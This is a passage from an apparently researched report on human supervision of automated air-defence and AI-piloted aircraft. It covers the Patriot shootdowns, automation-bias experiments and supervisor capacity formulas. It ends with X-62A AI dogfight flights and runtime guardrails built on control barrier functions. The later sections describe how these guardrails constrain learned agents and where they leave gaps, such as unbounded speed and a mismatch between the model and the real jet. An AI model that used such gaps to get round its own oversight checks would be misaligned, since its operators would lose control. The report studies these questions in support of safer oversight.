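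The training consisted largely of what the Army's board criticised as "rote drills". Crews rehearsed procedures until they qualified for duty, and the Army judged them on whether they completed the steps. They had little practice with difficult cases in which the label on the screen might be wrong, and their commanders expected them to trust the system without question. Operators trained this way can veto the system's decisions but have no basis for judging when they should. Hawley considers such a system fully automatic in practice. He adds that the official requirement for "positive human control", which nobody clearly defined, could amount to little more than "a warm body at the system's control station".

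The British board called the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado fully trained, but it also found that their training had concentrated on generic threats instead of Iraqi ones and had not focused on identifying false alarms. The crew had met an Army standard that left out the skill they needed, so the board's finding does not necessarily contradict him.

Hawley has some stake in this explanation because he had warned the Army about automatic mode in a 1992 paper. A member of the investigating team later told him the paper had predicted everything that happened. That is a good reason to take him seriously, but he may also give the explanation too much weight because it confirms his warning. He doesn't claim that training would solve the problem. People are bad at watching for rare events, and he thinks it unreasonable to expect reliable supervision of a complex automated system, even from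 better crews.

### Comparing the explanations

The Tornado would probably have survived if the criteria had been tighter, the transponder had worked, communications had been better, or the crew had not been instructed to fire early. Caplin (2004), then a British defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. A more useful question is which of these changes would also have saved the F/A-18.

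Tighter criteria for classifying a track as a missile might have excluded a descending Tornado, at some risk of missing a real missile on an unusual path. They probably would not have excluded false tracks, which can look exactly like what the software is searching for. Ding traces the faults to a development process in which the contractor, Raytheon, got serious feedback from operators only when the design was nearly finished. This explanation is persuasive for the IFF problems and the awkward automatic mode, which people had known about for years. It is weaker for the false tracks, which Ding concedes would have been difficult to discover during development.

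Missing communications explain even less of the F/A-18 shootdown than of the Tornado shootdown. The Tornado battery was operating nearly alone, and the British board thought a wider picture would probably have helped it. The batteries in the F/A-18 case were in contact with each other and with a command centre, and the error spread through that contact. They lacked information from a different kind of source. The Defense Science Board found that Patriot, the Navy's Aegis ships and radar planes could not reliably share and match their tracks, although people tended to assume that they did.

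Training and doctrine are difficult to separate, since the crews were trained to follow the doctrine. Ding doubts that more experienced operators would have done much better with so little time and information. This seems too pessimistic for the Tornado, because the crew only needed to hold fire a little longer, not identify the track. But the doctrine was to engage early, and they believed a missile was coming for them. A supervisor who delays an unmanned aircraft's attack will often risk only the aircraft, so an air force could have its supervisors wait longer.

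In the F/A-18 case, the policy was already to wait, and it failed because the director misunderstood what the system would do next. Better training, a setting between manual and automatic, or a control station that displayed the consequence of the order might have prevented that. Hawley's main complaint about the design is that automatic mode gives an operator few points at which to influence an engagement.

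### What changed afterwards

The quickest and crudest remedy came after the second loss, when the Air Force barred the batteries from firing, even in self-defence, unless it specifically approved the shot. No Patriot fired again in that campaign. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a battery to request approval, so the restriction protected friendly aircraft by largely giving up missile defence. Hawley considers it lucky that no more missiles came. Similar restrictions were still in force when he wrote in 2017.

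The British reviewing commander recommended an IFF check with a control authority after every take-off, and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. The US Army added oversight to its firing decisions, put incidents like those of 2003 into its training, and began teaching operators to question the system's classifications. Hawley welcomed the Army's acceptance that the system could be wrong. But training courses were not much longer, and soldiers still moved on before they were really proficient. In tests of new Patriot software, crews kept making the same kinds of mistakes, particularly when events departed from the script.

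### Whether air defence operators have only a nominal role

Bode and Watts argue that the problem goes well beyond Patriot. They catalogued 28 air defence systems and examined four that had shot down civilian or friendly aircraft. They conclude that as software took over more tasks, operators moved from active control to a role that is "minimal but impossibly complex". The operators may formally keep the final decision, but they don't understand how the system reached its classification, can't see enough of the situation to check it and have no time to think. Bode and Watts think states have come to accept this diminished role as normal without openly deciding to.

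The Patriot shootdowns fit this description well, but the other three cases support it less clearly. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people aboard. Its Aegis system correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending, so more trust in the system would have helped. Bode and Watts themselves think the evidence suggests that the Iranian battery that destroyed a Ukrainian airliner in 2020 was operated manually. They also cannot establish the operating mode of the launcher that shot down Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014.

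People also misidentify friendly aircraft when no automatic classifier is involved. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Technology and Society, 2019), by a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, describes how American F-15 pilots mistook two US Army Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi ones in 1994 and killed all 26 people aboard. A controller on a radar plane had cleared the helicopters to enter the area, but another controller on the same plane, who was talking to the F-15s, didn't know. None of the Patriot inquiries could compare the crews with people working unaided under similar pressure.

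A more basic problem with the evidence is that Bode and Watts chose their four cases because something had gone wrong. Such cases can prove that a human veto is sometimes meaningless, but they can't show how often, because when an operator rejects a false track, no aircraft is lost and nobody holds an inquiry.

This may have happened fairly often in 2003. Bode and Watts quote a reporter embedded with Patriot batteries, who described operators seeing false missile tracks on their screens, some of which were friendly aircraft and some nothing at all. Since Patriots fired at friendly aircraft only twice, crews may have rejected many other false tracks, or the tracks may have vanished before anyone had to decide whether to fire. To tell which, we would need to know how many times the software misclassified a friendly aircraft and how many of those errors a person caught. The Defense Science Board's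 public summary gives neither number, and its full report is classified.

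## Experiments on how many unmanned aircraft one person can supervise

Experimenters can plant errors in a simulator and count how many a supervisor catches, which the investigators of the Patriot shootdowns could not do. Since about 2000, researchers have run mostly small experiments in which students, officers and volunteers supervised several simulated aircraft. The researchers added more aircraft, more surprises or worse advice until performance fell.

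### The capacity formula

Estimates of how many aircraft one person can handle usually start from a formula called fan-out, which researchers first proposed for ground robots. The formula uses neglect time, which is how long an aircraft can go unattended before its performance becomes unacceptable, and interaction time, which is how long the supervisor then needs to correct the problem. *FleetScape* (2026), which describes a mixed-reality table for directing drone fleets, is a recent example of the formula's use in drone research.

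$$\text{number of aircraft} = \frac{\text{neglect time}}{\text{interaction time}} + 1$$

Suppose each aircraft can safely fly unattended for 120 seconds (its neglect time) and then needs 30 seconds of attention (its interaction time). While one aircraft flies alone, the supervisor has time for four others, so one person can supervise five. If a surprise cuts neglect time to 30 seconds and raises interaction time to 60, the same calculation gives 1.5 aircraft, which in practice means one.

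That second answer applies when every aircraft meets the surprise at once, as might happen if an enemy jammed the whole area. But one aircraft in trouble is enough to overload the supervisor. Each aircraft takes a share of the supervisor's time equal to its interaction time divided by the sum of the two times, which in this example is 20% for an aircraft operating normally and 67% for one in trouble.

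| Aircraft under supervision | Share of the supervisor's time |
|---|---|
| Five calm | 100% |
| Four calm, one in trouble | 147% |
| Three calm | 60% |
| Two calm, one in trouble | 107% |
| One calm, one in trouble | 87% |

*Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which performance fell significantly once people were busy more than 70% of the time. By that standard, the supervisor should start with three aircraft rather than five, and even two are too many once one of them gets into trouble. If an air force wants supervisors to have spare attention for surprises, they will therefore have little to do most of the time, and boredom also makes people miss things.

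### Waiting and lost awareness

The basic formula assumes that the supervisor turns to each aircraft the moment it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell add two delays. An aircraft may have to queue while the supervisor deals with another one, or the supervisor may not have noticed that it needs anything. Both delays count as waiting time:

$$\text{number of aircraft} = \frac{\text{neglect time}}{\text{interaction time} + \text{waiting time}} + 1$$

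In the calm example, an average wait of 30 seconds lowers the answer from five aircraft to three.

To measure these delays, Cummings and Mitchell recruited 12 people, nine of them serving officers or officer cadets. After up to two hours of training, each participant supervised four simulated aircraft on a mission to destroy enemy air defences. The aircraft flew themselves along planned routes, and the participant changed the plans when a new threat or target appeared or an aircraft developed a fault. The easier half-hour session had seven of these problems, and the harder one had 13, which came in bursts of two or three within a minute.

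Aircraft spent an average of 35 seconds waiting in queues, compared with 264 seconds needing help that the participant hadn't realised they needed. Typically, the participant forgot to fire and left an aircraft circling over its target, or let one fly into a danger area. When Cummings and Mitchell included the delays, the predicted capacity in the harder session fell by 36% to 67%, depending on which of four versions of the control software people used. It fell least with the most automated version.

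One version was meant to relieve pressure on participants by highlighting future moments when several aircraft would need attention at once and suggesting changes to the schedule, but it did worst of all the versions under pressure. In *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, another paper on the same experiment, Cummings and Mitchell report that busy participants became fixated on tidying the schedule and lost track of what the aircraft were doing. They treated a clash predicted for 15 minutes ahead as just as certain as one five minutes away.

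One overloaded participant concentrated on two of the four aircraft at a time and missed three targets. Another tried to keep up with all four, left one circling for nearly five minutes and missed six targets. Two people are not much evidence, but how to decide which aircraft to leave unattended seems worth teaching.

The improved formula still has no separate term for the time a supervisor needs to reorient after switching between aircraft, which Cummings and Mitchell couldn't measure. It also never gives a capacity below one aircraft, even if that aircraft has a jammed control surface and will crash before anybody can react. Finally, it accounts for time but not for the quality of decisions, so a supervisor who approves every attack after a one-second glance has a very short interaction time and therefore a very high calculated capacity.

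### Approval and veto control in the simulator

In 2002, Ruff, Narayanan and Draper published an early comparison of approval and veto control. Twelve people searched for targets with one, two or four simulated aircraft. The software's suggestions were always right for some participants and right 95% of the time for others. Participants performed better with approval control than with veto or fully manual control. However, according to Cummings and Mitchell, a follow-up experiment found no difference, so the advantage may depend on the details of the task.

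In the most automated version of Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, the aircraft armed and fired unless the participant vetoed the action within 30 seconds. The experimenters sometimes cancelled a target and announced this in a text message, so an aircraft that was working correctly could attack a target it no longer had permission to hit.

Across all four versions, participants destroyed seven cancelled targets in the harder session and one in the easier session. Each person nominally had three chances to make this mistake in the harder session and two in the easier one, so the error rates were roughly 19% and 4%.

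Cummings and Mitchell attribute the veto group's errors to automation bias, since it destroyed more cancelled targets than the groups using the two intermediate versions. The evidence is thin. People using the least automated version, who fired every weapon themselves, also made more of these errors than the intermediate groups. With three people in each group, none of the differences between versions was statistically significant. The effect of workload is more convincing, and it matters for approval control too, because a busy person can miss a cancellation and still approve the attack.

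### Wrong advice, false alarms and misses

In a 2007 experiment by Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman, 18 people chose which friendly unit should fire at which enemy target, using software whose advice was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Correct advice made people faster. When the more reliable software was wrong, decision accuracy fell more among people who received a recommendation than among those who received only organised information about the options. When the less reliable software was wrong, accuracy fell in both groups.

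A better aid can therefore make its remaining errors harder to catch. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review that found the same pattern elsewhere, with people making more automation bias errors when an aid was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. A target recogniser that works well for months and then makes errors in an unfamiliar landscape is close to the worst case for an operator trying to catch them.

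In 2006, Dixon and Wickens studied the effects of false alarms and misses separately. In two experiments, with 32 and 24 participants, people flew a simulated unmanned aircraft while searching for targets and watching for system failures, with an automatic alarm to help. After frequent false alarms, participants responded less well to the alarm and handled the failures worse. After frequent misses, they stopped relying on the alarm to report failures, so they watched the instruments themselves and did worse at their other tasks. Designers can trade one problem for the other by changing the alarm's threshold, but an unreliable alarm will cause at least one of them.

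Rovira and Parasuraman (2007) found in *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO)* that imperfect automation also significantly worsened the performance of professional air traffic controllers, possibly more when it missed conflicts than when it raised false alarms.

In 2007, Wickens and Dixon pooled the results of 20 studies and estimated that people do worse with an aid than without one when its reliability is below about 70%. Busy people kept depending on a bad aid to save effort for other tasks, even though they could have ignored it.

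The 70% reliability threshold is a poor standard for target recognition. It is an average over many tasks, and when targets are rare, most alerts from a recogniser well above it can still be wrong. In an unanticipated environment, nobody knows the aid's current reliability either, so nobody can tell when to switch it off.

### Groups of a hundred or more

Some recent trials seem to contradict the early experiments, which found that one person could supervise only a small number of aircraft. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating drone operations, reports that one person supervised 100 air and ground robots in DARPA field trials, although their workload repeatedly crossed an overload threshold. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes a trial in the same programme meant to test whether one operator could command more than 150 vehicles.

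Such numbers are possible because the operator gives orders to groups. Sending forty drones to surround a building may take no longer than sending four. Approving attacks takes more time as the number of targets grows, because each target needs its own decision. If 100 aircraft each requested approval once every ten minutes, and each request took 30 seconds to review, there would be 50 minutes of work every ten minutes, enough to occupy five people full time.

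The size of a group can also change suddenly, for example when a colleague's radio link fails and that person's aircraft pass to another supervisor. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of such changes on 34 online volunteers, who watched seven-second clips of between 4 and 24 drones and tried to name the colour of the one that vanished. When the number of drones changed by two from one clip to the next, accuracy hardly changed, though after a small decrease people still felt some of the strain from the previous clip. When the number changed by eight or more, accuracy fell after increases and rose after decreases. Hunt and colleagues acknowledge that real software could often flag a missing drone, so the task measures how well people keep track of a group rather than how well they would command one.

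Better displays may help somewhat. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026), 18 people monitored a ground vehicle and a drone for hazards. They rated their own awareness higher with touch signals than with a screen alone, and their workload did not increase. But these ratings can't account for anything the participants failed to notice.

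### Knowledge of AI and reliance on its advice

Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) reports the largest experiment on this question, with about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants decided whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received a recommendation, right or wrong at random, from an adviser described as either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

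People with the least background in AI had an estimated 20% chance of switching after AI advice. The chance peaked at 25% for people with a moderate background and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that people who know a little about AI become overconfident about what it can do, and that they learn its limits as they learn more.

The curve is suggestive, but it doesn't directly measure automation bias, because some of the people who switched were correcting their own mistakes. Participants also found the task very hard, averaging 2.65 correct answers out of five in the practice rounds, where guessing would give 2.5. People who can barely tell the aircraft apart have a fairly good reason to take advice. The upper end of the curve also rests on few people, because only 25 answered both factual questions about AI correctly.

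Kahn and colleagues later gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 young, university-educated members of the public from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and the comparison group 9.0%. In only the rounds where the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were about 8% and 18%.

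Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. This may not show widespread distrust of AI, because the figure apparently includes people who had already given the right answer and had no reason to change it. Kahn and colleagues counted anyone who didn't switch as rejecting the advice, and the number of trials in their analysis matches the total number of easy rounds with AI advice.

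The cadets' better results may come from their training, but the comparison can't prove this, because the cadets were all at one American academy, took the test three years later than the public, and scored 77% in practice against the public's 52%. The cadets still did better after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores and AI background, and neither factor predicted who would follow wrong advice. This weakens the case that general AI education explains the difference.

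Cadets paid attention to how well tested the adviser was, switching after 8.5% of recommendations from a thoroughly tested adviser and 4.6% from one still in testing. The public hardly distinguished between the two. The cadets' habit is useful if the label is accurate, but calling an aircraft "thoroughly tested" would be misleading in conditions that nobody had tested.

### Which skills help

The capacity experiments provide little evidence on whether flying experience helps a person supervise several aircraft. Nine of Cummings and Mitchell's 12 participants had flown, for an average of 120 hours, but the groups were too small to compare. In 2011, McKinley, McIntire and Funke compared 30 volunteers who were experienced pilots, experienced video-game players or neither. The pilots were best at managing several tasks at once, while the gamers were best at finding and tracking targets. Both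 groups landed a simulated drone better than the third group. These results suggest that gaming helps with searching a screen and that flying helps with deciding what to attend to next, which matters more when several aircraft need help. The study didn't test whether either group was better at noticing that the software was wrong.

None of these experiments isolates the value of knowing a particular system's weaknesses, as opposed to knowing about AI in general. A supervisor who has learned that a recogniser fails on overhead views has reason to doubt its labels for those views, while one who knows only that neural networks make mistakes has to doubt all labels equally.

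Better evidence supports practising with failures. In a 2008 experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 24 people ran a simulated industrial process with an automated adviser. Those who had seen the adviser fail during training later checked its advice more thoroughly. The Patriot crews had little practice of this kind. Checking takes time, so supervisors trained this way will have longer interaction times and should supervise fewer aircraft.

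Skills also fade when software does the work. In 2014, Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and found that their hand-flying was mostly intact, even when they rarely practised it. They had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and recognising instrument failures. This is a problem for supervision, which depends more on tracking and diagnosis than on hand-flying. An air force could have its supervisors train regularly without the software's help, but occasional practice at manual flying wouldn't be enough.

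### Supervisors as animal handlers

Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, proposes that people in charge of autonomous weapons should think of themselves as handlers rather than users, like soldiers who work with combat dogs. A handler can't inspect the dog's reasoning and knows it may disobey, but learns over time to sense when it is likely to misbehave. Wood argues that this familiarity matters more than whether a system is transparent or explains its decisions.

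The proposal would involve handlers throughout the system's life. They would be present while engineers train the software, and would see the data and the mistakes and try to trick or break the software. In the field, they would decide when to let the system "off the leash" and be accountable for what it did. Afterwards, they would help diagnose failures and have a say in retraining.

Much of this fits the experiments. Trying to break the software gives a handler practice with failures, and watching its training should teach the handler its particular weaknesses. The value of long acquaintance is more doubtful, because a handler whose system has behaved well for a year also has more reason to stop checking it. Wood accepts that familiarity doesn't automatically make a handler's predictions accurate, and that handlers also need some technical knowledge. He also says they should expect trouble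 in any new environment, which would at least encourage them to hold back there.

The comparison with dogs is weakest on feedback. A frightened dog usually looks frightened, but the Air Force's missile recogniser gave no such sign when it was failing. A dog handler also finds out quickly whether the dog was right, while the supervisor of a strike aircraft may never learn what was in a lorry the aircraft destroyed. Intuition can't improve without that information.

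Frequent software updates create another problem. A dog that was reliable in spring will probably be much the same in autumn, but an overnight update can change every aircraft in a fleet, leaving the handler with instincts based on the old program. Wood suggests pairing each handler with a program instead of an aircraft, mainly to prevent soldiers from risking their lives for a machine. He cites a bomb-disposal soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to recover a robot. Wood's approach would preserve the pairing when an aircraft is lost, but it wouldn't solve the problem of updates changing the program.

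Handlers could keep up, as Wood wants, by taking part in each retraining, but several hundred supervisors couldn't all do that every month. It would be more practical for a few handlers to try to break each new version and tell the others what had changed. This is possible because the copies of the software are identical, so a weakness found in one exists in all of them, which isn't true of dogs. But most supervisors would then have only second-hand knowledge, without the personal feel that Wood considers essential. Online learning would make the copies diverge and become more like individual animals. It would also change them during missions, when there is no retraining session for a handler to attend.

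Webb and Hunt (2026), in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, propose estimating during the mission whether a person's trust in a robot is sufficient for the task, and giving that person more direct control when it isn't. They reject the comparison of a rescue robot to a loyal trained dog because it doesn't match the simple decision cycles these robots run. They also expect people to work with a growing variety of robots and to have little chance of getting to know any particular one. Their approach copes better with frequent updates than the dog model does. But directly controlling one aircraft takes a lot of attention, so the approach would work badly for a supervisor already responsible for four.

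### From the simulator to combat

Nobody in these experiments could die or kill anyone, and it isn't obvious which way that distorts the results. Volunteers may accept bad advice because they have no stake in the task. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found strong signs of this. In the seven studies it reviewed where experts did tasks from their own work, the evidence of automation bias was much weaker or absent. On the other hand, a crew in combat could accept bad advice because they are afraid or exhausted, or because their commander expects them to trust the system, and volunteers face none of these pressures.

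The pace is also artificial. Cummings and Mitchell ran their missions about four times faster than real time, and Rovira's participants received wrong advice at least one time in five. Someone who meets an error every few minutes learns to expect more. A real supervisor might watch a system work correctly for months and become less vigilant, which a half-hour session can't reproduce. The participants also didn't have to fly an aircraft themselves, whereas a fighter pilot directing unmanned jets would.

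Simulators are least informative about unanticipated environments, because the experimenters have to script every surprise. When a new threat appeared in Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, the map showed it and the software had a control for changing the route, so the participants only had to notice the problem and choose a response in time. In combat, the supervisor may first have to work out what kind of problem it is, and the control station may have no suitable command. Capacity estimates from these experiments are therefore probably too high for such conditions.

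## The X-62A, a fighter flown by AI with safety pilots on board

Since December 2022, machine-learning software has flown a real fighter, the X-62A, through combat manoeuvres with pilots on board who could switch it off. The X-62A, also called VISTA, is a heavily modified two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School flies from Edwards Air Force Base in California. Engineers can program it to handle like other aircraft, and an upgrade before those flights let software control it.

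F-16s are unstable by design. A conventional flight control system constantly corrects the aircraft, and the pilot's stick movements pass through that system. In *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning*, test pilot Gregory Search (2025) explains that the X-62A's AI agents (programs that choose the aircraft's next action) also used stick, rudder and throttle inputs. The agents chose how to manoeuvre, while the conventional system kept the aircraft flyable.

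### Training in simulation

Most of the flights were part of Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a programme that DARPA began in 2019 to develop AI that pilots could trust in air combat. ACE started with dogfights, which are fought within sight of the opponent. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021) explains that pilots have to master dogfights before more complicated missions.

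The agents learned by reinforcement learning, in which an agent flies a simulated fight, gains or loses points depending on the results, and adjusts its behaviour to score better. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* puts the number of simulations in the "billions". One team gave its agent several policies (learned rules for choosing an action), each specialised for part of a fight, and software that switched between them.

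In August 2020 the winning agent beat an experienced F-16 pilot five times out of five in a simulator. Defense News notes that the agents had not yet learned to follow safety rules, including those that keep a pilot from breaking the jet. The human pilot, who had spent a career obeying such rules, may well have been at a disadvantage.

Before the live flights, the programme used offline learning to add structural limits, collision avoidance and what it called ethical requirements. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024) lists the ethical requirements as the training rules for mock combat, the zones in which weapons may be used, and clear lines of fire.

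### The flights of 2022 and 2023

The X-62A made 12 flights under AI control between 1 and 16 December 2022, according to the U.S. Air Force's *DoD artificial intelligence agents successfully pilot fighter jet*. ACE agents fought simulated opponents at close range, and agents from the Air Force Research Laboratory fought a simulated opponent at longer range.

In September 2023, ACE agents flew against a crewed F-16 for two weeks. They began defensively, moved on to attacks and finished with nose-to-nose passes. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their combined closing speed, as seems likely, they were covering 2,000 feet in just over a second. (Air & Space Forces Magazine gives Mach 2, and puts all 21 of the programme's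 test flights before the dogfights. The official release gives 21 as the total.)

Officials refused to say who won, citing national security. Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, said in December 2023 that the AI "wins routinely with the way they structured the test", but his remark doesn't make clear whether he meant the live flights or simulations.

The X-62A's two pilots monitored the AI and could disengage it at any time. They never had to during the dogfights, and Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who ran ACE for DARPA, said the same of the earlier flights. The aircraft also had automatic protections called safety trips. The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* describes them as code to keep the jet within its permitted flight envelope, prevent collisions and block unauthorised use of weapons. Officials have not published how often the safety trips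 intervened, so the lack of pilot disengagements does not show that the AI stayed within its limits unaided.

A speaker in DARPA's video says there were no violations of the training rules "in this test campaign", which could mean all 21 flights or only those in September. The statement therefore doesn't rule out a violation in the earlier flights, though nobody has publicly reported one.

There is even less detail about how the flights differed from simulation. In DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), Hefron reported no major issues but "some differences" after the December flights. Colonel James Valpiani, the school's commandant, later said the agents sometimes behaved in ways the team did not expect, but neither he nor Hefron gave an example.

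The team dealt with such differences by rewriting the software, changing more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical code over the 21 flights, often from one day to the next. Defense One's *An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight* (2024) reports that engineers could upload changes while the jet waited to take off, and that the crew could switch between versions of an agent during flight.

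That pace is excellent for research, but it makes the safety record harder to interpret because the software changed over the 21 flights. Even if it had stayed the same, 21 flights without a failure would be compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a failure rate as high as 13% per flight. The larger gap was in certification. Breaking Defense's *In a 'world first,' DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* (2024) records Valpiani's warning that no procedure yet existed for certifying an aircraft controlled by machine learning.

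### How the programme measured trust

ACE's leaders used "trust" in two senses. Valpiani used it to mean that an agent achieved its objectives while complying with the norms that human pilots follow. DARPA also funded research on whether pilots trusted the agent, an attitude that may not match how well the agent follows those norms.

The University of Iowa did much of this research in L-29 jet trainers with sensors in the cockpit. *Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation* (Highland, Schnell and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which nine pilots each managed a wider mission while an autonomous agent flew their aircraft in a dogfight. The researchers tracked the pilots' eyes, estimated their mental workload and recorded when they disengaged the agent. A pilot who rarely looks up to check the agent presumably trusts it. The measures broadly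 matched the trust pilots reported, but the team could not yet classify that trust as appropriate, excessive or too low.

*Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (Smith and Schnell, January 2026), an ACE-funded study, tested a system for directing pilots' attention between the agent and their other tasks. With the system, pilots trusted the autonomy more, performed better and had a lower workload. The better performance is encouraging for anyone who has to direct several aircraft from a cockpit. The higher trust is harder to judge, because the autonomy in these flights was only simulated. More trust is an improvement only if the agent is reliable enough to justify it, and is automation bias if the system is failing.

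### How a runtime guardrail works

If engineers can't certify what a learned agent will do, they can put a simpler program between it and the controls. This program, called a runtime guardrail, overrides any command that would break a stated safety limit. F-16s already have one for avoiding the ground. When it predicts a crash, it takes over, rolls the wings level and pulls up.

The newer mathematics starts with a safety function, $h$, which is positive while the aircraft is safe and zero at the limit. For an altitude floor, $h$ is just the height above the floor. Molnar, Kannan and colleagues (2024), in *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions*, use the general condition that $h$ may not fall too fast for its current value. In its simplest form this is

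$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha h$$

where $\alpha$ is a constant that the designers choose. A function for which some available command always satisfies the condition is called a control barrier function.

With a floor of 18,700 feet and $\alpha$ set at 0.1 per second, an aircraft at 20,700 feet has an $h$ of 2,000 feet and may descend at up to 200 feet per second. At 19,200 feet the limit is 50 feet per second, and at 18,800 feet it is 10. An aircraft that always descends at the limit approaches the floor but never crosses it, because its height above the floor shrinks as $e^{-\alpha t}$, which never reaches zero. The guardrail searches for the command that meets the condition and is closest to the one the pilot or agent gave.

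Real aircraft complicate this, because nobody can set a descent rate directly. When the pilot pulls back, the load on the wings increases and the nose comes up before the descent slows. Molnar and colleagues can deal with the delay by applying a similar condition to $dh/dt + \alpha h$, which also prevents the aircraft from approaching its descent limit too quickly. But their formula assumes that the aircraft can carry out every command it produces. They acknowledge that simply capping the commands at what the aircraft can do loses the formal guarantee.

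In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) solve that problem with a backup manoeuvre. Their guardrail, which they flew on the X-62A, continually predicts what would happen if the aircraft began this manoeuvre immediately. It uses the smallest value of $h$ along the predicted path as the safety margin, provided the aircraft can also complete the manoeuvre.

If the backup is a steady 3 g pull-up, the wings produce lift equal to three times the aircraft's weight. One g of that offsets gravity, leaving 2 g to stop the descent. An aircraft 2,000 feet above the floor and descending at 300 feet per second loses about 700 feet before it levels out, which leaves a margin of about 1,300 feet. At 600 feet per second, it would need about 2,800 feet. The guardrail would be too late at 2,000 feet and should have acted earlier, while the predicted margin was still positive.

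The guardrail then blends the two commands:

$$\text{command} = (1-\lambda)\times\text{pilot} + \lambda\times\text{backup}, \qquad \lambda = e^{-\beta\max(0,m)}$$

Here $m$ is the predicted margin, $\lambda$ is the backup's share of control, and $\beta$ sets how early the backup begins to take over. The table continues the example with $\beta$ at 0.002 per foot. The pilot pushes the nose down to command 0 g, while the backup continues to command 3 g.

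| Predicted margin | Backup's share of control | Blended command |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 ft | 2% | 0.05 g |
| 1,000 ft | 14% | 0.4 g |
| 500 ft | 37% | 1.1 g |
| 100 ft | 82% | 2.5 g |
| 0 ft | 100% | 3 g |

In a shallow dive, the descent speeds up while the load is below about 1 g and slows once the load is above that. The pull-out in this example therefore begins at a margin of about 550 feet, even though the pilot is still pushing down. The method keeps the aircraft safe without directly imposing the $dh/dt$ condition, because the backup has full control by the time the margin reaches zero and the backup's predicted path stays above the floor.

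The guarantee applies to Singletary and colleagues' mathematical model of the aircraft, which treats the jet as a single point, ignores wind, and represents its response to a command as a simple lag. Flight tests were needed to find out how much those simplifications mattered.

### Fourteen tests against a human pilot

The team flew 14 test points on five flights between 9 and 20 September 2024. A human pilot, not an AI agent, flew the X-62A every time and deliberately tried to exceed the limits. The backup manoeuvre was a level 180-degree turn, and a simple cap on the command limited the load on the wings. Singletary and colleagues count all 14 as successes and describe six in detail.

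| Limits | What the pilot did | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Load between 0.2 and 4 g | Pulled back hard, asking for far more than 4 g | The command stayed within the limit, but the measured load briefly exceeded it |
| Floor of 18,700 ft, ceiling of 22,700 ft | Climbed at the ceiling, then descended at the floor | The jet stayed between them |
| Geofence (a boundary on the map) | Flew straight at it, then tried to roll towards it for about 25 seconds | The jet turned and flew alongside the boundary |
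| Geofence and floor | Approached both together, nose about 5 degrees down | The jet banked to about 60 degrees and pulled up, and the pilot later took over to end the test |
| Geofence, floor and load | Flew at the boundary, turned away, then turned back hard with the nose down | The jet stayed inside both times, and the guardrail held the pull-up to 4 g |
| Geofence, floor and load | Tried to break the limits repeatedly for ten minutes | The boundary and floor held, with slight load overshoots |

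The overshoots were only fractions of a g. They happened because the real controls responded in a more complicated way than the simple lag assumed in the model, and a wider margin would remove them. Near the altitude limits, the jet also bounced gently up and down as control passed back and forth between the pilot and the backup. The team could have reduced this by giving the backup more authority, but chose to leave the pilot some control. The guardrail also activated rather far from the floor, which keeps an aircraft out of airspace it could safely have used.

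A more revealing problem was that the jet lost speed rapidly in some tests. The guardrail kept the jet within its set limits, but speed was not one of them. The team now suggests adding limits on pitch and angle of attack (the angle at which the wings meet the air). An unanticipated environment is quite likely to pose a danger that nobody thought to set a limit for.

It is uncertain how far these results apply to AI agents. The proof holds for almost any commands, whether they come from a human or a learned agent, but the flights measured the gap between the model and the real jet only under a human's inputs. A learned agent might reverse its commands much faster than a human can, and the simplified lag could be a poor description of how the jet responds to that. Molnar and colleagues tried their version with a neural network flying a simulated X-62A, but not in flight.

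In April 2026 the Test Pilot School tested rules designed to stop autonomous aircraft from exceeding limits set by users. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* calls them enhanced safety rules. The same programme, HAVE HOLIDAYS, installed an agent from an outside developer. That is closer to the test that is needed, but the Air Force has not published how severely any agent tested the rules or whether the rules kept the aircraft within its limits.

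### What guardrails can and cannot limit

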